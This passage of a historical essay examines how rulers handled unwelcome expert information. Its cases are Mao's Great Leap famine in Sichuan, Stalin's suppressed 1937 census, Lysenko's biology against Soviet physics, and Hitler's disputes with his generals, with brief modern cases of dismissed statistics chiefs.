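That condition may not hold. Officials in newly conquered areas might have been keener to prove their loyalty even without a purge, and the size of the result also raises some doubt. Doubling the number of purge victims goes with about 38 per cent more deaths at the line, but only about 4 per cent more across all counties. He and Wu think the smaller figure is an underestimate, but the larger one may include other effects of late conquest. They also cannot fully separate the effect of surviving officials' fear from the effect of replacing purged officials, although heavily purged counties did not change their party secretaries more often.

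Once officials had lied about the harvest, they found it hard to retract the lie. Higher reported harvests brought higher quotas, and when the grain was missing, officials accused peasants of hiding it. In Shizhu county in Sichuan, the head of one commune told his officials that anyone who refused to join in the beatings was a rightist. In parts of that commune, between 20 and 50 per cent of people died. According to He and Wu, Mao praised the false harvest reports because they helped him silence colleagues who opposed the Leap.

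Ambition had a similar effect. Alternate members of the party's Central Committee had much less status and power than full members, so they had more to gain from promotion. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) found that provinces run by alternates took about 3 per cent more excess grain than provinces run by full members, and attributes about 17 per cent of the excess death rate to this difference in rank. Removing the threat of punishment would therefore not have made every official honest.

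A leader who wanted the truth could still have gotten it. Xue Muqiao, who had directed the national statistics bureau, later recalled advising provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but keep the real figures in case the central government ever asked for them.

### How much was Mao's doing?

Bramall thinks historians who blame Mao have underestimated the role of local officials. If orders from above determined where people died, he argues, the famine should have been worst in Sichuan's productive and accessible counties, where the state could collect the most grain. He found no such pattern among 84 counties once he left out five on the Himalayan plateau, which grew little grain. Weather also explained little, since drought accounted for only about 12 per cent of the fall in food supplies in 1959.

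Neighbouring counties fared very differently. Mao visited both Pi and Guan, on the fertile plain around Chengdu, in March 1958. Officials in Pi set up Sichuan's first commune and took nearly three times as much grain in 1959 as in 1956. In 1960, 175 people in every thousand died there, compared with 50 in Guan and at most 37 in nearby Shuangliu. In Yingjing county, two zealous party secretaries sent so many farmers to make steel that much of the 1958 harvest rotted. In 1959 they took about 80 per cent of a ruined crop. Bramall concludes that officials could resist the worst orders and that some did.

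Bramall's county histories support this better than his statistics do. Where deaths do not follow output or location, the cause could be the choices of local officials or anything else he did not measure. The death rate also rose in almost every county in central and eastern Sichuan, and Bramall accepts that this was a failure of national policy. Local zeal explains why Pi lost so many more people than Shuangliu, but not why the rate for the whole province rose from 12 per thousand in 1957 to 54 in 1960, and He and Wu's results suggest that some of the zeal was a response to Mao's purge.

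## The Soviet census of 1937

In 1937, Soviet statisticians gave Stalin an almost exact count of the Soviet population, and he suppressed it because it contradicted what he had told the country. During China's Great Leap Forward, by contrast, officials falsified harvest figures before Mao saw them.

### The figure Stalin had announced

In January 1934 Stalin told a party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. In December 1935 he said it was growing by about 3 million a year and offered this as proof of prosperity. Planners expected about 180 million by 1937. But *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001) cites an archival estimate of only 160.5 million for the start of 1934, after a year in which the population had shrunk.

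Accounts differ on where the 168 million came from. *Polveka pod grifom "sekretno"* (Zhiromskaya, Kiselev and Polyakov, 1996), a Russian history of the census, traces it to planners who projected the 1926 growth rate forward. On that account, Stalin repeated a bad forecast. Mikhail Kurman, then a statistician in the central office, remembered that Stalin himself added about 8 million to the office's estimate and told its head that he knew which figure to give. The surviving tables in the archives show a similar gap, but officials compiled them only in the late 1930s, so they do not prove what Stalin saw in 1934.

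A census would test the claim, but the government postponed it from the early 1930s to 1935, then to 1936, and finally to 1937. Zhiromskaya and colleagues believe the leaders wanted to hide the country's losses. According to Volkov (1997), in *Kak stalo krivym zerkalo obshchestva*, Stalin edited the questionnaire himself, added a question about religion and greatly shortened the time allowed for the count. About 1.2 million census-takers carried it out in a single day, 6 January 1937.

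The 1937 census recorded 162,003,225 people, fewer than the government had published for 1933. Kraval' described this as an increase of 15 million since the 1926 census, whereas von Geldern gives an increase of 7.2 million. The lower figure probably comes from an incomplete total. Von Geldern's numbers imply a population of 156 million, the total Kraval' had reported in January before he added soldiers, passengers on trains and ships, and the prisoners and others whom the NKVD, the secret police, had counted separately.

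Kraval' had good reason to trust the full total. His staff compared the census forms with local lists of residents in 20,791 village councils and found 4,877 people missing, or about one for every four councils.

### What Kraval' wrote and left out

When Kraval' reported to Stalin and Molotov, the head of government, a group under Yakov Yakovlev was still examining the census. Yakovlev had run Soviet agriculture during the famine, so he had his own reasons to dislike the result.

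Kraval' could safely blame the registration offices because the leadership had already accused them, in 1935, of recording too many deaths and too few births. If that accusation had been true, the census should have found more people than expected. But Kraval' wrote that poor registration had inflated the population estimates, which implies that the offices had missed deaths. A careful reader could infer the famine from his explanation, but readers could also accept it without acknowledging the famine.

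He then praised the country's growth, noting that the population had risen by 1 per cent a year, compared with 0.58 per cent in Germany and 0.36 per cent in England. He listed the Far East, up 93 per cent, among the regions with fast-growing industry, and Karelia, up 92 per cent, among the growing national republics. Zhiromskaya and colleagues attribute the growth in both places to labour camps and settlements for deportees.

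One of his figures was closer to a falsehood. Stalin had said that the urban population had at least doubled, and Kraval' reported 51.9 million, almost exactly twice the 1926 figure. A secret note from the same winter gave only 43.7 million for officially recognised towns. The statistical office seems to have added most of the difference by counting more places as towns, which the loose rules of the time arguably allowed. Kraval' therefore adjusted a figure that depended on the definition of a town but did not change the population count, perhaps because Yakovlev's group could check it.

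Kurman was franker in a secret memorandum of 14 March, which tried to explain why the census count was 8 million below the lowest forecast of 170 million. He thought that about 2 million people had left the country, mostly from Kazakhstan, that the 1926 census had counted 1.5 million people twice, and that the new one had missed about 1 million. He attributed the remaining 3.5 million to deaths that the registration offices had not recorded, including at least 1 million in camps and places of exile. Kurman did not write directly of famine, but he estimated that 6.7 million people had died in 1933, compared with about 2.6 million in an ordinary year.

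The NKVD arrested Kurman that month and Kraval' on 31 May. Kurman lived to write his memoirs, but Kraval', who had been much more careful, was dead by the end of the year. Fear had not made Kraval' falsify the census total, but a total reported without its cause was of little use to anyone who wanted to prevent another famine.

### What the count revealed

The census found 15.8 per cent fewer people in Kazakhstan than in 1926 and 1.9 per cent fewer in Ukraine, although the population had grown in most of the country. The rural population of the Saratov region, on the Volga, had fallen by 40.5 per cent. Deaths account for only part of these declines, because many peasants had moved to towns or fled abroad, and the government had deported others. Tolts cites an estimate that collectivisation and the famine of 1932–33 killed about 7 million people.

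The census was taken some months before the mass executions of 1937–38 began, so it could not show them. By its own count, the NKVD shot about 680,000 people in those executions.

The census embarrassed the government over religion as well as deaths. After years of official campaigning against religion, more than half of those aged 16 and over told the census-takers that they were believers.

### The purge and the second census

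In September 1937 the government announced in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, that the census had grossly violated the principles of statistics. The NKVD shot Kraval' within days. In 1938 it shot his predecessor, Valerian Osinskii, and his successor, Ivan Vermenichev. *Russia's New Census*, a newspaper report from August 1938, relayed the official story that a "gang of wreckers" under Kraval' had falsified the count.

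Wheatcroft (2017), in *Purge of NKZem & TsUNKhU in 1937 and 1938*, concludes that the struggle over figures explains the purge of statisticians only to some extent. Stalin was killing senior officials throughout the government. Of the men executed, Vermenichev had taken over only after the count, and Osinskii was the brother-in-law of a well-known Trotskyist. The NKVD also arrested and shot Yakovlev, whose commission had condemned the census.

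Before the next census, held in January 1939, Pavel Popov, who had headed the statistical office until 1926, wrote to Stalin and Molotov. He warned them that the result would again be 14 to 18 million below expectations, and that the planners' expectations were at fault rather than any wreckers. This time Stalin took the advice. Wheatcroft points out that by the end of 1938 most of the people who could have gained politically from Stalin's mistake were dead. If that is why he accepted the shortfall in 1939, he had rejected it in 1937 because it was politically dangerous.

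Stalin still wanted a somewhat higher number. In February 1939 the new head of the office, Ivan Sautin, reported 167.3 million people, according to statmuseum.ru's *Censuses on the brink of the War*. On 10 March Stalin announced 170 million, and the official result became 170.6 million.

Tolts, in *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census*, describes how officials reached the 1939 total. They added people from special forms meant to catch anyone the count had missed, often without good reason, and raised the total by 1 per cent for a supposed undercount. To disguise the losses in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, they also reassigned to those republics the census forms of 758,743 prisoners held in camps in Russia. This did not change the national total, but the prisoners added to Kazakhstan's count made up 6.1 per cent of its official population.

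In 1951, an émigré who had run a regional statistics office described part of this under the pseudonym P. Galin. Another émigré, Vasily Marchenko, replied that such a falsification would have been too complicated and risky, and most specialists agreed with him until the archives opened around 1990. Demographers could then compare the raw results with the secret instructions for processing them. Their estimates of the true population in 1939 range from 167.6 to 168.9 million.

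They also confirmed the 1937 count, which most of them would raise by only 0.4 or 0.5 per cent. Tolts checked it by taking the lowest estimate for 1939 and subtracting 5.4 to 6.0 million for the excess of births over deaths in the two years between the censuses. This gives 161.6 to 162.2 million people for January 1937, a range that includes the figure Kraval' reported.

### What Stalin already knew

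During the famine, Stalin must have already heard most of what the census later showed about it. Blum (1996) writes in *Society, Politics and Demography* that it is impossible to claim the leaders were uninformed, because the archives contain the detailed reports they received.

Some warnings came from senior colleagues. In June 1932 two of Ukraine's leaders, Hryhorii Petrovsky and Vlas Chubar, wrote to Moscow that villages were going hungry and asked for grain. Stalin told Lazar Kaganovich, his deputy in the party, that he disliked their letters and that Ukraine had already received more than it should. Roman Terekhov, a party secretary in Kharkiv, recalled that when he reported famine, Stalin accused him of inventing fairy tales and suggested he join the Writers' Union. Terekhov told this story in 1964, when criticising Stalin was officially acceptable, so it is weaker evidence than the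 letters.

Stalin's correspondence with the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov is better evidence, because both men's letters survive. In April 1933 Sholokhov described starvation in his district on the Don and officials torturing peasants to make them give up hidden grain. Stalin believed enough of this to send about 2,000 tonnes of grain to the district and order an investigation. But he wrote back on 6 May that Sholokhov had seen only one side, and that the farmers were waging a "quiet" war against the Soviet government by withholding food. In January he and Molotov had ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus, on the grounds that enemies had organised the exodus.

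The government did send food to other famine areas that spring, but far too little. Like Mao after him, Stalin could accept a report of hunger but blame the hunger on enemies, which let him keep the policy that had caused it.

### What the government lost

The statisticians had planned more than a million tables from the 1937 census, filling about a hundred volumes. The tables would have shown planners the population's ages, occupations and schooling by region. Historians have found only a few dozen of them. The government had to count everyone again two years later, using a questionnaire that kept most of Stalin's changes.

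Volkov writes that the deaths of the leading statisticians meant their skills were no longer passed on, and that official analysis became weaker. More compliant experts did well. The economist Nikolai Voznesenskii, who had declared in 1934 that population data pointing to famine were the work of wreckers, was head of the state planning agency by January 1938. He also argued for raising grain estimates that were already more than 20 per cent too high. Wheatcroft says that grain statistics remained badly inflated until Nikita Khrushchev corrected them in 1953, after Stalin's death, when it suited him politically.

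Secrecy also did diplomatic harm, because foreigners who lacked the true count could imagine a worse one. In 1939, while the Soviet Union was negotiating with Britain and France, TIME reported that the missing census and the vanished statisticians had raised doubts abroad about Soviet strength. The government published its new figures partly to dispel those doubts.

### Official figures elsewhere

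Governments still publish flattering numbers, and satellites can help detect them. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared countries' reported growth with changes in how brightly they shone at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35 per cent, which would turn a true rate of 2 per cent into 2.7 per cent.

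Martínez found the gap mainly in parts of the economy that outsiders cannot easily check, such as investment and government spending. He found it only in countries that had become too rich for certain kinds of foreign aid, and so no longer gained by looking poor. Both findings suggest that autocracies exaggerate their growth, rather than producing more for each extra lamp. His method cannot show whether the ruler ordered the exaggeration or believes it.

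Elected leaders have also removed the people responsible for unwelcome figures. In January 2022 Erdoğan dismissed Sait Erdal Dinçer, the head of Turkey's statistical institute, weeks after it reported annual inflation of 36 per cent, the highest in 19 years. Erdoğan gave no reason in the decree. Opposition politicians had accused Dinçer of making inflation look too low, and a group of independent economists put inflation at about 83 per cent. A few months after he left, the institute stopped publishing the average prices of the goods it tracked, which made its figures harder to check.

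In August 2025 Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the US commissioner of labor statistics. Hours earlier her bureau had reported weak hiring in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Trump said the figures were "rigged" to make him and his party look bad, but offered no evidence. The bureau routinely revises its estimates as more employers reply to its survey.

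Both dismissals came after publication, so neither government suppressed the figure, and both officials lost only their jobs. Their colleagues may still have become more cautious. The American bureau, at least, went on publishing bad news. In September 2025, under an acting commissioner, it reported that the country had lost 13,000 jobs in June, the first monthly fall since 2020.

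## Ideology against results: Lysenko's biology and nuclear physics

Stalin treated some of his experts differently from his statisticians. In August 1948 he let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose promised harvests had repeatedly failed, ban genetics throughout the Soviet Union. The following spring, party officials called off a conference that was to condemn leading physicists for "idealism". The usual explanation is that Stalin needed an atomic bomb and dared not upset the people who were building it. If that is right, he spared experts from punishment only where a mistake would soon show. The documents support only part of this account.

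### Lysenko's promise

Winter wheat needs a cold spell before it will flower, so farmers sow it in autumn and risk losing the seedlings to frost. In the late 1920s Lysenko, who came from a Ukrainian peasant family, proposed chilling the seed first and sowing it in spring. This treatment, *vernalisation*, can make the plants ripen sooner. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky point out in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (2019) that Russian, American and German researchers had already studied it without finding that it raised yields.

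Lysenko claimed that it did. He also believed that chilling seed changed the plant's descendants, so that farmers could "retrain" a crop to suit their climate. This idea, the inheritance of acquired traits, is associated with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent later denied that genes exist. Geneticists answered that cold alters how one plant develops but not the genes it passes on, so its seed will need chilling again the next year. To get a lasting improvement, breeders have to cross plants and select the best over many generations.

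Stalin's government wanted new crop varieties quickly, because collectivisation had damaged farming and much of the country was going hungry. According to Medvedev's *Stalin och Lysenko* (2003), a decree of August 1931 cut the time allowed for producing a new variety from ten or twelve years to four or five. Lysenko promised to do it in two or three. Siegelbaum, in *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, adds that the leaders liked his plain speech, which contrasted with the caution of academic scientists.

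In November 1929 four specialists wrote in the national farming newspaper that vernalisation was promising but needed thorough testing before farms adopted it. Borinskaya and colleagues suggest that official pressure made even this assessment too favourable. The government ordered the immediate use of vernalisation in 1931. By 1935 it was clear that the method took far too much labour and could stop seeds from germinating. Lysenko blamed enemies, and Stalin was ready to believe him.

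### From patron to prisoner

Nikolai Vavilov, the most important of Lysenko's opponents, had once helped him. Vavilov was a botanist and geneticist who had collected seeds in about 50 countries because he thought breeders could use them to end hunger. In 1929 he became the first president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Lysenko had begun his work on how cold affects plants at a breeding station that belonged to Vavilov's institute. After the famine of 1932–33, Yakovlev, then in charge of agriculture, told Vavilov to help Lysenko in every way, and Vavilov did so in good faith.

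Vavilov lost the presidency in 1935. The police later shot his successor, and Lysenko took the post in 1938. In June 1939 Lysenko and Prezent complained to Molotov that Vavilov's public remarks were anti-Soviet. The following summer the agriculture ministry sent Vavilov to collect plants in western Ukraine, where the police arrested him in open country, almost without witnesses. A court sentenced him to death in 1941. The authorities reduced the sentence to twenty years, but he starved to death in prison in January 1943. Medvedev notes that neither Stalin nor Lysenko signed any of the arrest papers, and believes that officials arranged this to hide their part in the arrest.

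### The events of 1948

Lysenko was in trouble again after the war. Soviet biologists kept sending complaints about him to the party's Central Committee. He had also begun to deny that plants of the same species compete with one another, which turned many Darwinists against him.

On 10 April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, a young chemist who headed the party's science section, criticised Lysenko in a lecture to party propagandists. Zhdanov was the son of Andrei Zhdanov, one of the most powerful men in the Politburo, and later married Stalin's daughter. Stressing that this was his personal opinion, he said that both schools of biology had achievements, but that Lysenko had done direct harm by suppressing other approaches. He evidently did not know that Stalin had privately told Lysenko the previous October that the future belonged to Lysenko's school. Stalin may have received candid advice this time only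 because his officials had misjudged what he wanted to hear.

Lysenko wrote to Stalin on 17 April. Kojevnikov (1998) explains in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work* that party custom required people in authority to accept criticism from below, so Lysenko could not simply object to his critics. He cleverly got around this in the letter by presenting his own school as a persecuted minority and Zhdanov as the person in authority. In May he offered to resign.

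Stalin took Lysenko's side. Dmitri Shepilov, who had approved the lecture, recalled Stalin telling the Politburo that the real culprits were Shepilov and the elder Zhdanov. The diary of the minister Vyacheslav Malyshev is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. According to Malyshev, Stalin said on 31 May that the party had no room for personal opinions. He also said that Lysenko had made mistakes as a scientist and needed supervision, but that destroying him would help his opponents.

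Yuri Zhdanov recanted in a letter to Stalin dated 10 July, the *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee* (1948). He apologised for trying to reconcile the two schools and called himself "an ardent Michurinist", after Ivan Michurin, a Russian fruit breeder whose name Lysenko had borrowed for his doctrine. But he also told Stalin that Lysenko had produced no important crop varieties and was running agricultural science badly. He mentioned improved buckwheat, hemp and citrus plants bred by geneticists, who complained that Lysenko's followers were keeping the plants out of use. Stalin therefore had a fair summary of Lysenko's practical record three weeks before the ban, from a man who was trying to please him.

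Stalin edited Lysenko's report for a special session of the agricultural academy, and on the night of 27 July he went over the changes with him for about an hour. The session opened on 31 July. The Politburo had already let Lysenko's side add members to the academy, and the organisers worked so quickly and quietly that most of Lysenko's opponents did not attend. The geneticist Iosif Rapoport heard about the meeting by chance and had trouble getting into the building. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics.

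Lysenko waited until the last day, 7 August, to announce that the Central Committee had approved his report. Medvedev says that the Committee had not approved it and that Stalin told Lysenko to say it had. Three of the eight recanted at once, and the others did so later, except Rapoport, whom the party expelled. *Pravda* also printed Zhdanov's letter on 7 August, including his complaints about Lysenko's results.

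### What Stalin changed in the report

Lysenko kept the typescript with Stalin's handwriting on it and liked to show it to visitors. The historians Vladimir Esakov and Kirill Rossianov found it in the party archive in the early 1990s. According to Medvedev's account of their findings, Stalin had gone through all 49 pages. He struck out a section on the false foundations of "bourgeois biology". He wrote "Ha-ha-ha! And mathematics? And Darwin?" beside Lysenko's claim that all science depends on class. He also changed "bourgeois genetics" to "reactionary genetics" and took the word "Soviet" out of the title.

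Stalin laughed at the most Marxist argument in the report, so it is hard to argue that he banned genetics because Marxism required it. He did keep some ideology, replacing "bourgeois" in one place with "idealist", also a term of abuse. Kojevnikov observes in *President of Stalin's Academy* that talk of class had become marginal in Soviet ideology by the late 1940s, so Stalin may partly have been correcting an out-of-date political line.

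One of Stalin's additions is better evidence of what he believed. It said that the Lamarckians of the early twentieth century had been closer to the truth than the followers of August Weismann, the German biologist who denied that acquired traits are inherited. Lysenko's draft already defended Lamarck, so Stalin had no political need to add this. He had expressed similar views in a 1906 article, long before he heard of Lysenko.

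### Why Stalin backed Lysenko

Medvedev thinks this belief was the main reason Stalin supported Lysenko. Stalin kept large greenhouses at his country houses and grew lemons near Moscow, which one visitor had to taste and praise several times. In Medvedev's view, Lysenko invented evidence for ideas that Stalin already held.

Stalin also badly wanted more grain. Another famine, after the war, killed about 2 million people. In December 1946 he gave Lysenko seed of branched wheat, an ancient kind with very large ears. The plants had to grow far apart in rich soil, so a field of them yielded no more than ordinary wheat. The following October Lysenko reported the first harvest to Stalin. Near Odessa the wheat had produced 500 kg per hectare, half the regional average. In Omsk frost had killed it, and near Moscow yields ranged from 400 to 3,000 kg per hectare.

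Lysenko had reported these failures to Stalin, who replied that Odessa was too dry and Moscow had too little sun, and suggested trying Kyiv or western Ukraine. Stalin then sent copies of the report to the whole Politburo. Lysenko promised 10,000 kg per hectare for 1948, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 or 800. The larger sowing that year also failed, and the newspapers did not mention it.

Stalin's reply was sensible advice about a single trial of a southern plant. But a ruler who explains every bad result this way will never learn that the plant is no good. Bénabou's patients reasoned in much the same way when they went on doubting a diagnosis as their symptoms worsened. The hope of grain alone would not have favoured Lysenko over the geneticists, who had results of their own. The physiologist Boris Zavadovskii reminded the August session that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat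 and rye that geneticists had bred.

Nationalism also helped Lysenko. He told Stalin that Western genetics served racism and eugenics, and the Cold War made any scientist with foreign friends look suspect. But Stalin softened the attacks on the West in Lysenko's report. And in 1950 he intervened in a dispute among linguists, rejecting Nikolai Marr's revolutionary, home-grown theory in favor of the internationally accepted method of comparing languages.

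Some historians see the ban as part of a drive to control scientists. Medvedev says that Stalin wanted a single leading authority in every science, and the session gave him one in biology. Kojevnikov doubts that the wider campaign had a consistent aim. The party boasted of five great ideological successes in scholarship between 1947 and 1951, but they followed no common doctrine. He thinks the party invited scholars to criticise one another, and the results depended heavily on how well each faction handled these disputes. A wish for control could explain why Stalin wanted the dispute in biology settled, but he could have settled it in favour of the geneticists. The best explanation of why he did not is his own view of heredity.

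### What the ban cost

Nobody knows how many biologists died because of Lysenko. The police shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938, but some of them might have died in the wider purge anyway. The link to Lysenko is clearer at Vavilov's plant institute. In an incomplete list, Borinskaya and colleagues count at least ten leading researchers there who were shot or died in prison, another 12 who survived long sentences, and more than 26 who lost their jobs after Vavilov's arrest.

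In the autumn of 1948, universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an official inquiry into the history of Soviet genetics, estimated that several thousand people were dismissed, demoted or stripped of leading posts. At least three biologists killed themselves. Officials destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists used for research, and no new Soviet genetics textbook appeared until 1963.

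The harm to harvests is much harder to measure. A recent article on Lysenko and modern attacks on medicine is titled *Anti-science kills*, but any count of people who starved because of his biology would be mostly guesswork. The state's seizures of grain and the disruption of collectivisation explain the famine of 1932–33 far better than vernalisation, which farms had barely begun to use. Later, the largest loss was probably from better crop varieties that reached farmers late or never, and no records show how much more farmers would have harvested with them.

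Some breeders limited the damage by lying about their methods. Pavel Lukyanenko had used genetics to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the August session he said he had followed Michurin. This protected his work, but it also gave Lysenko's doctrine the credit for a wheat bred using the genetics that Lysenko was banning.

### The cancelled physics conference

Soviet philosophers accused physicists of idealism, the view that objects do not exist independently of the mind. *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union* (Pechenkin, 2025) traces the charge to a book Lenin wrote in 1908–09. Quantum mechanics was an easy target because the Danish physicist Niels Bohr held that what we can say about a particle depends on how we observe it. In April 1948 the philosopher Aleksandr Maksimov called Bohr's philosophical position garbage, and he disliked Einstein's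 theory of relativity even more.

After Lysenko's victory, the minister of higher education proposed a national conference on how to teach physics in line with Marxist philosophy. Sergei Vavilov, a physicist, Nikolai's brother and president of the Academy of Sciences, joined in the proposal. Kojevnikov thinks Sergei wanted to keep some say over the outcome. The organisers met 41 times, rehearsed the speeches and told two physicists to prepare criticisms of their own mistakes. They booked a hall for 600 people and set the opening for 21 March 1949, but the conference never took place.

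Physicists tell the story that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, warned his political chief, Lavrentiy Beria, that the conference would delay the bomb. In *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999), the historian Vladimir Vizgin argues more broadly that physicists used the bomb to fend off ideological attacks throughout the 1940s and 1950s, and that this saved their science from the fate of biology. They had a strong argument, because nuclear physics depends on both relativity and quantum mechanics.

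Kojevnikov searched the archives and found no document that supports the story about Kurchatov. The party's Secretariat made the decision on 9 April, and he saw no sign that Beria or Stalin took part. Kurchatov was not yet in a strong position, because the first Soviet bomb did not explode until August. Kojevnikov also says that nobody could safely have told the leadership that true philosophy might damage true physics.

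He suspects instead that Sergei Vavilov quietly arranged the cancellation. When the minister asked to move the conference to 10 May, Vavilov's signature was missing from the request for the first time. Shepilov advised the Secretariat to postpone the conference, without naming a date. The Secretariat agreed, apparently with little thought, and nobody revived the plan. Vavilov seems to have been in the room on other business. This is suggestive, but it does not prove that Vavilov arranged the outcome. The lack of any record in the archives also does not prove that Kurchatov never spoke to Beria, because men in their position could settle such things in conversation. Pechenkin's conclusion, that no document explains the cancellation, is the safest.

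The conference might also have done less harm than its reputation suggests. The draft resolution accused individuals, such as Abram Ioffe and Pyotr Kapitsa, of bowing to the West or lacking patriotism. By Kojevnikov's account, nobody on the committee attacked quantum mechanics, and the accusers did not target people working on the bomb. Physicists at Moscow University and those at the Academy of Sciences were mainly fighting each other over jobs and prestige. Kojevnikov expects the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics without banning any theory.

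### Bombs and harvests

Even without the story about Kurchatov, the bomb clearly affected how Stalin thought about science. Medvedev believes that American and British success in atomic physics persuaded him that scientists needed money more than ideology. In March 1946 the government tripled the science budget. Medvedev also thinks Stalin expected Lysenko to do for farming what Kurchatov was doing for physics. If so, he gave both men great authority for the same reason, but he could discover more easily in physics than in farming whether he had chosen the wrong man.

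A bomb test takes place on a known day, and everyone present can tell whether the bomb has exploded. If Kurchatov's physics had been wrong, he would have had little else to blame for the failure. A harvest takes a year and depends on rain, soil and thousands of farm workers, so Lysenko and Stalin could always blame a bad one on something other than Lysenko's biology. A slow and uncertain test also makes it easy to credit the wrong person with a success, as happened with Lukyanenko's wheat.

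This makes it plausible that quick, clear tests protect good advice, but the comparison cannot prove it. Stalin had a cherished theory of heredity but no known theory of the atom, so physicists were not contradicting him. Other subjects also did well without producing a bomb. Soviet chemists were attacked for using resonance theory, which applies quantum mechanics to the bonds in molecules, but Pechenkin finds that the campaign did little damage to research. The linguists whom Stalin supported had no weapon to offer him either. The evidence would be stronger if Stalin had held a firm but mistaken belief about a weapon and a failed trial had made him give it up.

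### Khrushchev's support for Lysenko

Lysenko's results did eventually count against him. Reports of his failures reached Stalin, and in 1951 Prezent lost his posts. The next year Stalin allowed a botanical journal to criticise Lysenko's theory of species. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock, 2009) describes harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee at this time. After Stalin died in March 1953, Lysenko won over Nikita Khrushchev with new promises of higher yields.

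In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party leadership to end Lysenko's domination of biology. They included Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, two leaders of the nuclear weapons programme. Lysenko soon lost the presidency of the agricultural academy, and geneticists found shelter in new laboratories inside physics institutes. But Khrushchev kept Lysenko as his personal adviser on farming. He rejected the physicists' advice on biology even though he depended on them for weapons and had seen those weapons work.

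In June 1964 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, spoke against electing one of Lysenko's allies to the Academy of Sciences, and the members voted the candidate down. In July Khrushchev threatened to break up the academy. His colleagues removed him from power that October, and Lysenko lost his protector. But Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August session, became president of the agricultural academy in 1965 and held the post until 1978.

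## Was the rejected advice better? Hitler, Stalin and their generals

The geneticists were right about Lysenko, and Stalin could have confirmed it by comparing harvests. A general's advice is harder to judge, because nobody can test how a rejected plan would have gone. Some of the advice Adolf Hitler rejected was worse than his own judgement. He is the usual example of a ruler who lost a war by overruling his professional advisers, but those advisers wrote much of that account themselves.

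### Who told the story

Franz Halder was chief of the German army's general staff from 1938 until Hitler dismissed him in 1942. After the war he led a group of former officers who wrote more than 2,000 studies of their campaigns for the US Army's historians. The Americans were interested because they thought they might have to fight the Soviet Union, and they had few other sources because Soviet archives were closed. In 1949 Halder also published a pamphlet, *Hitler als Feldherr* ("Hitler as Commander"), which blamed Hitler for the great mistakes of the war. The German officers' reputation lasted for decades. The foreword to Wray (1986), a US Army study of German defensive methods in Russia, offered their resourcefulness as a model for American commanders.

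Halder's wartime diary is a better source than his pamphlet, but Megargee warns in *Rejecting Catastrophe* that Halder edited it heavily after the war. The entries that make him look foolish are the most believable, since he had reason to cut them. In one, dated 3 July 1941, less than two weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he wrote that Germany had won the campaign "inside of fourteen days".

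### Planning the invasion

Hitler decided to invade the Soviet Union, but Megargee finds that his generals broadly agreed. They regarded the country as a mass of inferior Slavs under Jewish leadership and thought one good blow would bring it down. They expected to win in eleven to fourteen weeks and believed the Red Army had 2 million men, when it had more than 5 million. On 11 August Halder admitted in his diary that they had underestimated "the Russian colossus". The army had reckoned with about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360.

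The generals did not object to Hitler's aims either. On 27 March 1941 the army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, told senior officers that one race was fighting another. Three days later Hitler told the senior commanders that this would be a war of extermination and that the usual rules would not apply. Megargee knows of no source from the time that hints at resistance. In some places people welcomed the Germans as liberators from Stalin, and the Germans treated them even worse than he had. An officer with no moral objection could still have warned that such treatment would make the enemy fight harder.

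Accurate intelligence might not have stopped the invasion. In 1942 Hitler told Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, the Finnish commander, that he would have called anyone crazy who said a country could start a war with 35,000 tanks. According to *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), he added that knowing this would have made the decision harder, but he would still have invaded. Hitler may have been showing off to an ally, but the remark was not embellished later, because a Finnish sound engineer secretly recorded the conversation.

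### Moscow or Kiev

By August 1941 the German armies had advanced hundreds of kilometres, and Halder and most of the other generals wanted to attack Moscow next. They argued that the Soviets would commit all their forces to defending the capital, so the Germans could destroy them there. Hitler thought Leningrad and Ukraine were more valuable. He overruled the generals, and on 25 August part of the central army group turned south. Within a month the Germans had surrounded Kiev and taken more than 600,000 prisoners.

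After the war Halder and others claimed that this detour had kept Germany from taking Moscow, and perhaps from winning the war. But on 5 October 1941 Eduard Wagner, the army's chief supply officer, wrote that Hitler's military judgement constantly astounded him and that Hitler had so far "always acted correctly".

Many historians now doubt that either plan could have won the war. In *Kiev 1941*, Stahel argues that the invasion force was already exhausted by late August. In July alone 63,000 German soldiers had died, and the tank divisions lacked the time and spare parts to repair their losses. An advance on Moscow would also have left the Soviet forces around Kiev on the German army's flank. But Hitler's victory at Kiev was so large partly because Stalin refused to let his troops retreat, which Hitler could not have counted on, so its size does not prove that he had reasoned well.

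That autumn Hitler was in some ways more realistic than Halder. On 1 September he approved an assessment that Germany might not defeat the Soviet Union in 1941. In November Halder met the chiefs of staff of the armies in the east at Orsha and proposed advancing at least 250 kilometres beyond Moscow before the winter pause. Everyone there objected, including his own staff. When Otto Eckstein, a supply officer, explained how little was reaching the front, Halder replied that his calculations gave good reason to worry, but that war also took a little luck. Halder rejected accurate information from his subordinates, much as he later accused Hitler of doing.

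### Standing fast, and Halder's dismissal

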